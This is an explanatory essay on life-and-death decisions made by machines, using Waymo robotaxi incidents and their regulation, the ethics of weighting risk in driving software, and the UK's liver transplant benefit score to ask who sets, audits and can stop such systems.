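# Machine decisions over life and death: who controls them, who audits them, and whether humans would decide better

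## What it means for a machine to make a life-and-death decision

Machines now make or shape many decisions on which lives depend. Software drives taxis, helps decide who gets a donor liver, marks possible tumours on scans and selects targets for weapons. A machine decision is one in which a system's output determines the outcome without a person choosing in each case. If a person must approve the output first, it is a machine recommendation. Most of the debate about these systems concerns who controls them, who can check them, and whether people would decide better. Driverless cars provide the fullest evidence, because researchers can compare their crashes with those of human drivers on the same streets.

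One of those cars, a driverless taxi belonging to Waymo, hit a nine-year-old girl in Santa Monica, California, on the morning of January 23, 2026. According to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), a preliminary report by the US agency that investigates transport accidents, the car had just dropped off a passenger at an elementary school. It was travelling empty at 17 mph under a 25-mph limit, about 40 feet past the end of a 15-mph zone. The girl got out of a car queuing in the opposite lane and ran into the road in front of the Waymo. It braked, struck her near its right headlight and stopped almost at once. She walked to the kerb with minor injuries.

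No person chose the car's response. A Waymo worker in Michigan became involved only after the impact, to call 911 and later direct the car to the side of the road.

Waymo thinks the car did well. Its *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) puts the speed at impact below 6 mph and, using the company's own model, estimates that a fully attentive human "in this same situation" would have hit the child at about 14 mph. But the estimate assumes the same approach speed, so it covers only the last moments and leaves open whether a careful person would have been driving more slowly past a school at drop-off time. The federal vehicle-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), is investigating a similar question. Its opening notice, *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026), covers whether the car "exercised appropriate caution" and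 how Waymo intended its cars to behave near schools, an intention that people formed before the car set off.

### What people decided beforehand

A system's makers choose its objective, the quantity they build or train it to maximise or minimise. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes part of the training for its cars, in which a simulated car receives rewards or penalties for its actions and the driving model shifts towards those that score well. A second model, the Critic, grades the driving. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) lists the Critic's criteria as safety, obedience to traffic law, smooth turning and comfortable braking. These goals can conflict. A car that crawled past every queue outside a school would hit a child less hard in a collision, but would delay its passengers and everyone behind it. Waymo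 does not give the goals' weights in these posts.

The company has also added separate software that checks each path the driving model proposes against physical limits and traffic law, and can block it. People wrote those limits too. A check against the posted speed limit would not have flagged the car's speed in Santa Monica, since 17 mph was legal where the crash happened.

Waymo once relied heavily on recordings of manual driving for training data, but its cars' driverless miles now far exceed them. The Critic flags poor driving in those miles, and the company generates better alternatives for the model to learn from. The model's training therefore depends on what its makers count as poor driving.

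In *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (2025), Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues describe the twelve criteria that their employer, Waymo, applies before releasing new software. One compares how well the car and a reference driver avoid collisions in conflicts that other road users start. Another compares the car's predicted collisions per million miles with a rate derived from human driving. A third sets target rates for improper stops and slowings. Senior managers on a Safety Board approve the targets in advance and later approve the release. The paper omits the targets, so outsiders can't tell what results Waymo accepts. Favarò and colleagues say that nobody can yet total the risks from so many sources in numbers, so the board makes an overall judgement instead of relying on a single score. Waymo acknowledges in *Safe to Deploy* (2025) that the industry has no consensus on how to decide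 that a car is ready.

Finally, people chose where the cars would go. The same board caps the fleet's mileage and divides it among cities, which limits how often the cars meet any given danger. CBS News' *California DMV expands permitted areas for Waymo robotaxis* shows that, until November 2025, the state also confined Waymo to the San Francisco Peninsula, San Jose and, mainly, the city of Los Angeles. Waymo's *Advice Letter 0004*, a filing with the state's utilities commission, records that the Department of Motor Vehicles approved a larger area on November 21.

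These people decided how a car would respond when a child ran out in front of it, and how often that was likely to happen, but none of them decided anything about this particular child.

### From recommendation to unsupervised decision

Machine decisions differ in how much a person can intervene at the time. A simple test is what happens if the person does nothing. A recommendation has no effect until somebody approves it, while a decision that a person can veto goes ahead unless somebody stops it. Some decisions take effect before anyone could see them, so nobody can stop them.

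Engineers describe roughly the same range by a person's place relative to a "loop". In *Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom* (2025), a human "in the loop" keeps the main authority to decide, while one "on the loop" supervises and can step in. The phrase has mixed origins, which may be why people use it so loosely. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) traces it to three fields. In aviation, the human was there to prevent unintended harm; in autonomous weapons, the human authorised the strike; and in machine learning, the human supplied feedback for training.

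A diagnostic aid usually recommends and leaves the decision to a person. For example, software may mark a suspicious patch on a chest scan, but a radiologist writes the report. The radiologist has minutes to disagree, and the patient isn't treated on the basis of the software's output alone. Whether the software recommends or decides depends on how the hospital uses it. If the hospital uses the same output to sort the queue, the software decides who waits, and a scan it rates as harmless could wait three weeks.

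Cars spread along the scale, and the usual way to place them is by the levels that the standards body SAE International defines. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), from a US road-safety institute that insurers fund, explains them in plain terms:

- At Level 2, the car assists, and the driver must stay alert and ready to take over at all times. Ford's BlueCruise is an example.
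- At Level 3, the car drives itself in specified conditions without constant supervision, but a person must sit in the driver's seat and take over on request. Such cars are very rare.
- At Level 4, the car does all the driving with no human supervision, within set places and conditions. Waymo's taxis belong here.

The important division is between Levels 2 and 3. In SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), only systems at Level 3 and above perform the complete driving task. A driver who is watching can veto a Level 2 system's decisions. IIHS warns that supervising is monotonous, drivers' attention fades, and many drivers trust the technology too much. At Level 4 the car must bring itself to a safe stop when something fails, and in an emergency like the one in Santa Monica no one sees the decision in time to veto it.

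Even a driverless taxi moves along the scale within a single trip. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes a Waymo in Austin, Texas, that stopped for a school bus with its red lights flashing and stop arms out. The software sent a remote worker the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The worker, who held the decision for those few seconds, wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past the bus. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, four of them before the Waymo moved, and nobody was hurt.

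Weapons can operate under any degree of human control. An operator may confirm each target, watch a defensive gun that fires unless someone aborts, or launch a munition that selects its target out of radio contact. In some places the law decides how much control is required. *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026), an interview study, includes a participant in defence surveillance whose national law makes a human responsible for lethal decisions, so a human cannot merely supervise the system, however capable it becomes. This is one interview, and is little evidence of what armies do elsewhere.

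A system's official place on the scale may also understate how much it decides. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025), which grades software by the role left to its user, lists "meaningless approvals" among the unsolved problems of systems that ask for permission. If a doctor accepts every flag without looking, the machine is making the decision, even if hospital policy treats its output as a recommendation.

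### Who holds which power

Any such system involves several parties. The developer builds it and the operator uses it. Waymo does both and owns its cars, whereas a hospital usually buys its diagnostic software and an army usually buys its weapons. A regulator permits or forbids the system's use. An auditor checks the system against a stated standard and can report a failure. The people at risk may be passengers or patients, but they may also be people who never chose to deal with the system, such as road workers or a child on her way to school.

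Control over the system consists of three separate powers. The first is the power to set the rules, which include the system's objective, the standards it must meet and where it is used. The second is the power to correct, restrict or stop the system once it is running. The third is the power to inspect enough of the system and its record to tell whether it works as its makers say.

Waymo's difficulties with freeway roadworks in 2026 show that different organizations can hold the first two powers. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which Waymo submitted, describes what led to a recall. In April the company reviewed six events in which its cars had driven past ramp-closure signs into construction zones in Phoenix. On May 18 seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes under construction. Both times an internal committee restricted freeway driving,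 and in June the Safety Board decided to recall 3,871 vehicles for a software update. On November 5 three cars entered another closure south of San Francisco. Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026) reports that the Department of Motor Vehicles called the cars an "imminent hazard" and barred them from every freeway in the state until Waymo shows that it has fixed the problem. Paoletto's *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (2026) dates the order to November 11. The department could bar the cars from freeways even though it did not write their software and cannot repair it.

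The power to inspect is more uneven. NHTSA can examine how Waymo meant its cars to behave near schools. Independent researchers have much less information. Companies must report crashes but not the miles they drive, as IIHS points out, and only Waymo volunteers its driverless mileage, so outsiders cannot calculate how often other companies' cars crash. Waymo has also given access to an auditor, the testing firm TÜV SÜD. CleanTechnica's *Safety audit of Waymo comes to some surprising findings not* (2025) quotes Waymo's description of the audit, which covered how the company manages its safety case, the structured argument that its system is safe enough to use. This kind of audit does not test how the cars drive.

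The people at risk hold none of these powers directly. The Austin school district has come closest, since it reported the cars that passed its buses and the NTSB has made it a party to the investigation.

### Misses and false alarms

A system that looks for danger can fail in two ways. It can miss a danger that is there, or raise an alarm when there is none. Take a detector that examines 1,000 street scenes, of which 100 contain a pedestrian. The detector gives each scene a score, and its makers choose how high the score must be before the car brakes. The numbers are invented:

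| Setting | Pedestrians missed, of 100 | Empty scenes that trigger braking, of 900 |
|---|---|---|
| Brake only when fairly sure | 5 | 9 |
| Brake on slight suspicion | 1 | 90 |

Moving to the more sensitive setting lowers the miss rate from 5% to 1% and raises the false-alarm rate from 1% to 10%. This prevents four misses but adds 81 needless stops, so it reduces total harm only if a miss is, on average, more than about 20 times as bad as a needless stop (81 divided by 4). For a car that might kill someone, that condition seems easily met.

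The choice is harder where pedestrians are scarce. If only one scene in 1,000 contains a pedestrian, as might be true of a freeway, the same change of setting causes about 2,250 needless stops for each miss it prevents. The better setting may therefore be different there, even though the detector and the value of a life are the same. Choosing where the system will run thus includes choosing a setting, which requires a judgment about how bad each error is, however much data is available.

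False alarms can injure people, because a needless emergency stop throws a car's occupants around as much as a necessary one. Mogg (2026) reports in *Waymo And Zoox Robotaxi Test Drivers Left Injured From Self-Driving Cars* that hard braking has injured people who test these cars. A stopped car can also cause a crash behind it, which is one reason Waymo's release criteria cover improper stops as well as collisions.

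Some failures come from how a machine ranks hazards rather than from misses or false alarms. Waymo's recall report attributes the freeway incidents to cars that failed to recognise a construction zone, gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards, or both. Better detection would help with the first problem, but not when a car detects the zone and gives it too little priority.

### Four meanings of "better placed to decide"

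People who argue over whether a machine or a person should decide are often answering different questions.

The most familiar question is whether machines or humans make fewer errors. For driving there is a fairly good answer, since IIHS found that Waymo's driverless cars had 68% fewer police-reportable crashes per mile than human drivers in the same places. But that finding covers one task in four cities, so it can't be applied to identifying tumours or selecting military targets.

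A detector that makes fewer errors than a person can still distribute them unfairly. Suppose the 100 pedestrians in the example were 80 adults and 20 children, and the detector missed two adults and three children. Its overall miss rate is 5%, but the rate is 2.5% for adults and 15% for children. If the gap recurs and chance does not explain it, the detector is systematically biased. A person might miss more pedestrians overall but miss adults and children at more similar rates.

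It also matters whether anyone can find and correct the errors. Waymo updated the software in every affected car within two weeks, and no one could do the same for the human drivers who passed the school bus in Austin. But cars that run the same software share its faults (a correlated error), and seven of them drove into roadworks on the same day. The November incursions also suggest that a correction may not work even when it reaches every car.

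The remaining question is who has the right to decide at all, and accuracy does not settle it. The law that the defence interviewee described keeps lethal decisions with a human "regardless of technical capability". The objection that a machine has no right to decide is weaker for cars. Nobody asked the child in Santa Monica whether she accepted driverless taxis on her street, but nobody asks children about human drivers either, and in both cases a state permit stands in for their consent. A human driver does give people someone to blame, and part of the unease about machine decisions is the fear of a responsibility gap, a harm for which no person meets the usual conditions of blame.

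## Who sets the rules a machine decides by

Engineers can program a car by writing rules, such as "stop at a red light" or "leave 1.5 metres when passing a cyclist". Written rules make value choices visible. Whoever picked 1.5 metres decided how much delay to drivers the cyclist's safety was worth, and anyone who reads the rule can object. But engineers soon meet situations that the rules handle badly. A car that may never cross a solid line will stay stuck behind a broken-down van, so somebody has to write an exception and decide how clear the oncoming lane must be before the car can cross.

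In systems such as Waymo's, a trained model now proposes the car's path. The model has a very large number of internal values, and no single one sets how far the car stays from a cyclist. Engineers program such a car by choosing what it learns from and how its driving is scored. If they penalize harsh braking too heavily relative to near misses, the car learns to brake late, even though no engineer wanted that.

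Training data also carry values, particularly when a model imitates people. The psychologist Ian Walker fitted a bicycle with a distance sensor and found that motorists passed about 8.5 cm closer when he wore a helmet (*Drivers overtaking bicyclists*, 2007). Other researchers dispute the result, but if it is right, a model that copied those motorists would give helmeted cyclists less room, even if no one at the company had considered the matter.

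Someone also has to choose the pass marks used in testing. Suppose one version of the software injures ten car occupants and two cyclists over some simulated distance, and another injures six occupants and five cyclists. If the pass mark is based on total injuries, the second version does better, with 11 against 12, but a company that also capped cyclist injuries at three would reject it.

Different people in a company make these choices. Engineers design the scoring, data teams decide which recordings to keep, and safety analysts propose pass marks that managers approve, as Waymo's Safety Board does. An engineer may change a weight in a settings file because the test cars were braking too often, even though the same weight would cause an outcry if a minister announced it.

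### Weighing one person's risk against another's

A simple way to write such a choice down is to give each possible path a cost and take the cheapest:

cost of a path = Σ (weight × probability × harm), summed over everyone at risk

The probability is the chance that the path injures a given person, the harm is how bad the injury would be, and the weight is how much that person's injury counts compared with anyone else's.

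Take a car passing between a cyclist on one side and a lorry on the other. Suppose that hitting the cyclist does 10 units of harm to the cyclist, and that striking the lorry does 4 units to the car's passenger and none to the lorry driver. The table gives invented collision numbers for a million such passes, and the total cost under three sets of weights:

| Car's position | Cyclist hit | Lorry struck | Cost, equal weights | Cost, cyclist counts triple | Cost, passenger counts triple |
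|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close to the lorry | 2 | 40 | 180 | **220** | 500 |
| In the centre | 6 | 12 | **108** | 228 | 204 |
| Close to the cyclist | 14 | 4 | 156 | 436 | **188** |

With equal weights, the car keeps to the centre. It moves towards the lorry if the cyclist counts triple, and towards the cyclist if the passenger does. The road and the collision risks are the same in each case.

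The calculation also works backwards, from a car's position to the weights it implies. A car that keeps to the centre behaves as if a passenger's injury counted for between about 0.36 and 2.5 times as much as an equal injury to a cyclist, since outside that range another position would result in less weighted harm. A learned system therefore has implied weights even if nobody wrote any, and someone could estimate them by measuring enough of its overtaking.

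Equal weights do not make the formula neutral, because somebody still has to decide how many broken legs are as bad as a death. Age can also affect the result through the probability and the harm. An older pedestrian is more likely to die from the same impact, so a car that minimised deaths would give older people more room, while one that minimised lost years of life might favour the young.

The vehicle could also wait behind the cyclist until the lorry has gone. That removes nearly all the risk, so waiting always scores best unless the formula counts delay as a harm. Ten seconds' delay on each of a million passes adds up to about 116 days of passengers' time, and someone must decide how many injuries the delay would have to prevent to be justified.

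Adding up everyone's risk can also hide a large risk to one person behind small reductions for many others. Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp, engineers and ethicists in Munich, tried to correct for this in *An ethical trajectory planning algorithm for autonomous vehicles* (2023). Their planner adds terms that protect the person at greatest risk and keep risks more equal, and it sets a maximum acceptable risk. This makes the ethical choices easier to see, but somebody still has to decide how much each term counts.

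### What people say they want

The largest survey of whom people would want a driverless car to save ran on a website. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) reports the results. Visitors saw a driverless car that could not avoid a fatal crash and chose which of two groups should die. The scenes varied nine features, including the number of people in each group, their age, sex, fitness and social status, and whether pedestrians were crossing legally. The researchers compared answers across many randomly generated scenes to estimate how much each feature shifted the choice. They collected 39.6 million decisions from 233 countries and territories.

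The strongest preferences worldwide were for saving humans over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. The preference for the young was much weaker in an "Eastern" group of countries that included Japan and Saudi Arabia. The preference for humans over pets was weaker in a "Southern" group that covered much of Latin America. Respondents in more individualistic countries put more weight on the number of lives.

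These answers are a poor basis for setting weights. The visitors chose to take part, and young, educated men were over-represented. The website also made them favour one group over the other, which can make a slight preference look like a wish to discriminate. In *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles* (2020), Bigman and Gray added the option of treating both groups equally, and most people chose it when the groups differed in features such as sex or social status.

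People also want different things from other people's cars than from their own. Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan surveyed nearly 2,000 Americans for *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* (2016). In one survey, 76% thought it more moral for a car to sacrifice its single passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. Respondents liked the idea of others buying such cars but preferred to ride in one that protected its passengers. Their median stated likelihood of buying a driverless car was 21% if the law required the sacrifice and 59% if it did not. The researchers concluded that such a law could lead to more deaths by delaying a safer technology. That depends on the remote chance of being sacrificed putting people off buying, and a survey devoted to that chance probably exaggerates its effect.

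In 2017 an ethics commission appointed by Germany's transport ministry and chaired by the former constitutional judge Udo Di Fabio published twenty rules for automated driving. The rules give human life priority over animals and property. In an unavoidable accident, software may not distinguish between people by age, sex, or physical or mental condition. The commission allowed programming that reduces the total number of injuries, but held that the people who create the risk of travel must not sacrifice those who are not involved. It also held that no standard rule for a true dilemma, a choice of one life against another, could be beyond ethical question.

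The German parliament wrote part of this into road traffic law in 2021. A driverless car's accident-avoidance system must give human life the highest priority and must not weigh lives by personal characteristics. The law thus overrides the preference for sparing the young that Moral Machine participants showed globally. In the cyclist example, it would forbid giving an elderly cyclist's life a different weight, but it does not specify where in the lane the car should drive.

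### Whether the dilemmas matter

Many engineers think this debate is beside the point. Andrew Chatham, an engineer on Google's driverless-car project, which became Waymo, told the Guardian in 2016 that its cars had never had to choose between two potential victims. Chatham said that a car facing such a choice had usually made a mistake a few seconds earlier, and that the answer was almost always to brake. The Santa Monica crash fits this view, since the car did brake and the open question is about its speed before that. The website's visitors were also told who would die on each path, which a car can't determine for certain from its sensors.

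This is a good objection to scenes in which a car must kill somebody. It does not apply to the case of the cyclist and the lorry, where nobody need be hurt on any particular day but the car must still choose a position in its lane. Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan make this reply in *The Trolley, the Bull Bar, and Why Engineers Should Care About the Ethics of Autonomous Cars* (2019). A slight shift towards cyclists makes almost no difference to one journey, but over millions of journeys it changes who is injured. They compare this shift to bull bars, the metal frames on the front of some vehicles, which protect the vehicle but make a collision worse for a pedestrian. Regulators restricted bull bars because of injury statistics, without having to decide whom any one driver should hit.

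Car makers had already worked on the problem as ordinary engineering. The transport researcher Noah Goodall noted in *Can You Program Ethics Into a Self-Driving Car?* (2016) that Google had patented a way for a car to shift within its lane, away from a large truck and towards a smaller car on the other side. Human drivers sensibly do the same, but it moves some risk from the driverless car's passengers to the people in the smaller car.

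### How the UK ranks patients for a liver

Medicine has the fullest record of people choosing such weights. There are never enough donor livers, and until March 20, 2018, the UK offered each one first to the local transplant centre, where doctors usually chose their sickest suitable patient. NHS Blood and Transplant, the public body that runs organ donation, then began to rank patients nationally by a calculated score. The national ranking covers livers from donors who died of a brain injury, about half the total, according to the British Liver Trust, a patient charity. Livers from donors whose hearts had stopped still go to the nearest centre, where doctors choose who gets them.

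NHS Blood and Transplant's *Deceased Donor Liver Distribution and Allocation* (2025) sets out the steps. A liver goes first to people whose own liver has suddenly failed, then to certain other urgent groups, including some children. If none of them takes it, the computer makes a random draw. With 90% probability it offers the liver to patients with chronic liver disease or liver cancer. Otherwise it offers it to patients with rarer conditions, in order of waiting time. On the main list it considers patients within 20 kg of the donor's weight, applies blood-group rules, and calculates for each person a transplant benefit score:

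score = expected days alive in the next five years with this liver − expected days alive in the next five years without a transplant

The current score uses 16 facts about the patient, including age, type of disease, blood results, kidney support, and the size and number of any tumours. It also uses six facts about the donor, including age, cause of death and diabetes. It does not count time spent waiting. The computer offers the liver to the patient with the highest score. If the surgeon declines it, the offer passes to the next patient.

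#### Who chose the score

NHS Blood and Transplant's *The new National Liver Offering Scheme*, a set of slides from before the launch, shows how the choice came about. A working group compared the existing system with three other rules. One gave the liver to the patient likely to die soonest without it (need), another to the patient likely to live longest with it (utility), and another to the patient with the biggest difference between the two (benefit). Statisticians simulated each rule on the 1,287 patients who joined the list in 2013:

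| Rule | Died or became too ill for a transplant | Total patient-years of survival |
|---|---|---|
| Existing system | 93 | 4,581 |
| Need | 48 | 5,187 |
| Utility | 95 | 4,779 |
| Benefit | 48 | 5,262 |

The working group recommended benefit as the objective in November 2014. The Liver Advisory Group approved it in principle in May 2015, after scrutiny that included patient groups. NHS Blood and Transplant's *Terms of Reference for Organ Specific Advisory Groups* gives one vote in that group to each transplant centre and one to a representative for child patients. So the people who chose the objective were mostly transplant doctors, working from a comparison by statisticians.

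The comparison supported a national system much more strongly than it supported choosing benefit over need. The benefit and need rules led to the same number of deaths, and the benefit rule added only 75 patient-years, or about 1.4%. The need rule would also have been easier to explain.

#### Why younger patients lost out

The five-year limit hurts younger patients, as an example shows, using round numbers close to what the score typically predicts for each age group. A patient in their sixties would live 300 of the next 1,826 days without a transplant and 1,600 with one, for a score of 1,300. A patient in their thirties would live 900 days without a transplant and 1,600 with one, for a score of 700, so the older patient gets the liver. But if the transplant would let the older patient live 12 years and the younger one 35, it would add about 11 years to the older patient's life and about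 31 to the younger patient's, even if the younger patient could survive four years without it.

Narayanan, Wang and colleagues, in *Does the UK's liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?*, attribute the limit to the data, since the developers had only five years of follow-up readily available. They also note that most groups of patients do about equally well over five years with a new liver. Predicted survival with a transplant therefore barely separates patients, and the ranking mostly reflects how soon each would die without one. This fits the simulation, where ranking by benefit and ranking by need gave nearly the same results. In 2015, three years before the launch, a patient group had warned of the effect on younger patients.

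The gap in waiting times between younger and older patients widened after the launch. BBC News' *Young people wait four times longer for liver transplants* gives an average of 172 days for patients aged 26 to 39 under the old system, about 40 days more than for those over 60. By 2023 the gap was 156 days. If the headline's "four times" is accurate, older patients were then waiting about 50 days and younger ones about 210, so most of the change came from shorter waits for older people. The scheme aimed to reach people before they died, which makes the wider gap less damning. But that is little comfort to someone like Sarah Meredith, a 31-year-old with cystic fibrosis who had then been waiting for two years. According to the Financial Times' account, retold by Narayanan and colleagues, Meredith learned of the score by accident and found that doctors could not override it and that there was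 no appeal. The health service repeatedly told her she would not understand it.

#### Whether it saved lives

Allen, Taylor and colleagues (2024), in *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom*, found that significantly fewer patients died on the waiting list in the scheme's first two years than before, and that survival after transplant was no worse. Allen and Taylor work for NHS Blood and Transplant, which runs the scheme. Because the scheme introduced national sharing and the score together, a before-and-after comparison cannot separate their effects. Narayanan and colleagues suspect that national sharing and a better measure of need caused much of the improvement.

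The longer record is weaker. In NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review*, from October 2025, the share of patients who died or became too ill for a transplant within a year of joining the list was 10% to 11% before the launch and has ranged from 6% to 12% in the years since. The pandemic disrupted part of the later period, but the scheme has not kept that share below the old level in every year.

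The same review records several changes that people had to make to the system, each of which moved some patients up the list and others down. In September 2019 an untested change altered which patients appeared in the ranking, and staff removed it eight days later. In October 2022 statisticians re-estimated the score's parameters. The earlier version had predicted that cancer patients would live longer without a transplant than otherwise identical patients without cancer, so, according to Narayanan and colleagues, it rarely offered cancer patients livers in its first three years. In May 2023 the service stopped considering whether patients without cancer were in hospital.

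#### What patients asked for, and the official review

Seven patient organisations set out their objections in PSC Support's *NLOS Review* (April 2025). (PSC is a disease of the bile ducts that often begins in early adulthood.) They accepted that fewer people were dying on the list, but they found the score's weights unclear and wanted independent experts to review the calculation. They asked the service to look beyond five years, reconsider how much age counts, and include quality of life, because a score built on survival ignores years of pain, exhaustion or constant itching. One patient, who had a transplant at 27, had planned suicide while waiting for it.

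The official review agreed with much of this. PSC Support's *NLOS*, a response to the September 2025 draft, describes recommendations for a need-based score that includes quality of life and other clinical factors. Age would no longer count as an unadjusted variable. Patients would get an appeals process and a tool to calculate their own priority. The charity also noted that changes to the scheme already agreed by advisers had still not been made after more than five years. Manas (2025) announced in *Medical Director Bulletin* in December 2025 that the review was complete and would be implemented. The objective chosen in 2015 thus lasted at least a decade, and the review now favours a version of the rule that had come a close second.

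### A formula outsiders can check

Outsiders could find the fault in the liver score because they could calculate the score themselves. The surgeon Ewen Harrison and colleagues built a web tool to calculate it, and Meredith used the tool to see how the system scored her case. Narayanan and colleagues argue that a person can see how changing one input changes the output without following the mathematics. They add that the public lists of inputs drew attention away from the more important choice of what the score predicted.

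Nobody outside Waymo can give its software a scenario with a cyclist and a lorry, then change the cyclist's age to see whether the decision changes. The company names its broad goals but withholds the weights and the release targets. It has commercial reasons for secrecy, and publishing a learned model's internal values would tell the public very little. Test results would be more useful, such as how much room a company's cars leave for cyclists at different speeds, or how many injuries its simulations predict for passengers and for people outside the car. The liver service cannot hide a longer wait for the young, because it counts everyone on its list, but nobody keeps such a list of people on a street, so a small shift of risk onto cyclists could go unnoticed for years.

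### Who should set the weights

Experts have the best claim to set the probabilities, because only people who know the data can estimate how long a patient will live or how often a manoeuvre ends in a collision. Specialists did eventually correct the cancer error. Experts have a much weaker claim to set the weights. Surgeons don't learn in training whether 31 years for one person should outrank a few urgent months for another. In the liver case, the specialists chose a five-year limit because they lacked better data, and they kept it after patients had explained what it would do.

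Owners and passengers have an interest in the answer, since their own lives are at stake. In 2016 Christoph von Hugo, a Mercedes-Benz manager, told Car and Driver that the company's cars would save the people inside first. Its parent, Daimler, then denied that this was its policy. The cyclist example shows the problem with letting owners choose how much weight a passenger gets. Counting the passenger triple prevents eight collisions with lorries per million passes but causes eight more collisions with cyclists, which do more harm. Someone who travels by car and bicycle equally often would be worse off overall, yet each owner would still be tempted to choose that weighting. For a driverless taxi, the company makes the choice, and the passenger, not the cyclist, is its customer.

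The public has a claim to set the rules because it bears the risk. Its preferences in the abstract are not much help, as the Moral Machine shows, because they vary by region and by how the researcher asks, and some of them are prejudices. Patients who commented on an actual scheme were much more helpful, and saw the problem with the five-year limit before the experts acted on it. Organ services have begun to give patients a formal role. According to the bulletin that announced the end of the liver review, NHS Blood and Transplant has recruited patient partners for its advisory groups, which now need them present for a quorum.

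But public pressure does not help everyone equally. The News International's *NHS prioritises children for heart transplants after policy backlash* (2026) reports that on December 2, 2026 the same service gave children much higher priority for adult donor hearts, after protests from doctors and families. Children had been waiting five times as long as adults. The change may well be right, but it moves some adults down the queue, and a 58-year-old with heart failure is unlikely to attract a campaign. Krishna Menon, then president of the British Transplantation Society, made the same point about livers to BBC News: "any adjustment to favour one particular group will inevitably disadvantage another group".

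Of these, only elected bodies answer to both the passenger and the cyclist, or to both the young patient and the old one. They are slow and can't set lane positions or survival models, but they can decide which differences between people may count, as the German parliament did, and whether a health service should maximise years of life or reach the sickest first. Narayanan and colleagues want such a decision made democratically before public bodies adopt scores that maximise total benefit. A legislature could also require companies to disclose how their software divides risk between passengers and everyone else, which would let people argue about the result without seeing the code.

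## Who can monitor, restrict and stop a system in use

Before release, people can only predict how a system will behave. Once it is running, controlling it requires the ability to notice a fault, change its behaviour, and stop the system everywhere or only where the fault is dangerous.

The company that runs a driverless taxi has the most power to monitor, restrict and stop it. Waymo collects data from its cars and can send each one new software. Its internal Field Safety Committee, which restricted the cars' freeway driving, can act within a day of an incident.

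Nobody outside the company can change how the cars drive. Outsiders notice faults through bus cameras, police reports and videos from passers-by, and some can stop a car. A passenger can press a button to request a stop, though the car's software determines where it pulls over. A police officer can block its path. Under a California law that took effect in July 2026, emergency officials can also tell a company to keep its cars out of an area, such as the streets around a fire, and the company has two minutes to direct its cars away.

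### What remote assistants can do

Waymo's remote assistants see a car's camera views and answer its questions, but they don't drive it. The car's software controls the steering and brakes and can reject their answers. This protects passengers if the connection fails, because the car never relies on an assistant to avoid a collision. It also means that an assistant can't prevent one, and in Santa Monica the assistant's first job was to call 911.

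Speed is part of the reason. In a February 2026 letter to Senator Edward Markey, Waymo said the connection delay is typically about 150 milliseconds from its US centres and 250 from those abroad. A car at 65 mph covers about 24 feet in 250 milliseconds, which is tolerable, but it covers nearly 480 feet in the five seconds a person might need to read a question, look at the pictures and answer. Remote help therefore suits a car that has already stopped, and even then the person can be wrong, as the assistant was about the school bus in Austin.

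There are also few assistants. Waymo told Markey that about 70 were on duty at any time, for a fleet of about 3,000 cars. That may be enough when cars need help at different times. On December 20, 2025, a power cut in San Francisco knocked out traffic lights across much of the city. Waymo's cars could treat an unlit traffic light as a four-way stop, but some sent requests for an assistant to confirm. So many requests arrived at once that the answers were delayed and cars stood still in the road. If each answer took 30 seconds, 70 assistants could handle 140 requests a minute, and the last of 1,000 cars sending requests together would wait about seven minutes.

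A Senate investigation has raised concerns about how driverless-car companies use these workers, according to the trade magazine School Bus Fleet. After its cars drove into freeway roadworks in May 2026, Waymo expanded the help that these assistants can give a car inside a closure, according to NHTSA's record of the resulting recall.

### What regulators can do

US federal law doesn't require the government to approve a new car. The manufacturer certifies that the car meets federal safety standards, which cover things like brakes, lights and airbags but not how well software drives. A company that adds its own driving software to an ordinary car therefore needs no federal permission to put the car on the road.

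NHTSA's main power comes later, through recalls. A company that finds a safety defect must report it within five working days and fix it free of charge. This counts as a recall even when the fix is a software download. NHTSA can also investigate, demand records and order a recall. Before ordering one, it must present its evidence and hear the company's answer, and the company can then challenge the order in court. NHTSA cannot suspend permits to drive because it does not issue them.

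Congress has been trying to write a law for driverless cars since 2017. The SELF DRIVE Act of 2026, a House bill, would have required manufacturers to prepare a safety case and limited states' power to regulate how the vehicles perform. It would also have raised the number of vehicles a company can exempt from federal standards each year from 2,500 to 90,000. A House subcommittee approved the bill in February, but Waymo's recalls in November still went through the older system.

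In California, a company needs a permit from the Department of Motor Vehicles to run cars without a driver, and the department decides which roads they may use. To carry paying passengers, the company also needs a permit from the Public Utilities Commission. If the cars endanger the public, the department can immediately restrict or suspend its permit, as it did in 2023 with Cruise, then Waymo's main rival. NHTSA has to show that a defect exists, whereas California can keep the cars off the road until the company shows that it has dealt with the defect.

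Other states have had less power. Texas had no permit to withdraw when Waymo's cars began passing school buses in Austin, because it did not require state authorisation until 2026. State law also prevented the city from making its own rules.

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 gives ministers more extensive powers. They must authorise a vehicle before it can be used as self-driving, and the Act requires it to meet the standard of "careful and competent" human drivers. A named company is responsible for how the vehicle drives. Ministers can demand information, require changes, impose fines, and suspend or withdraw the authorisation. They must also monitor how authorised vehicles perform in general. A taxi-like service needs a separate permit, which requires the consent of the local taxi-licensing authority, so a British city would have a veto that Austin lacked. But the government planned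 only small pilot services from spring 2026 and the full scheme in the second half of 2027, so these powers are largely untried.

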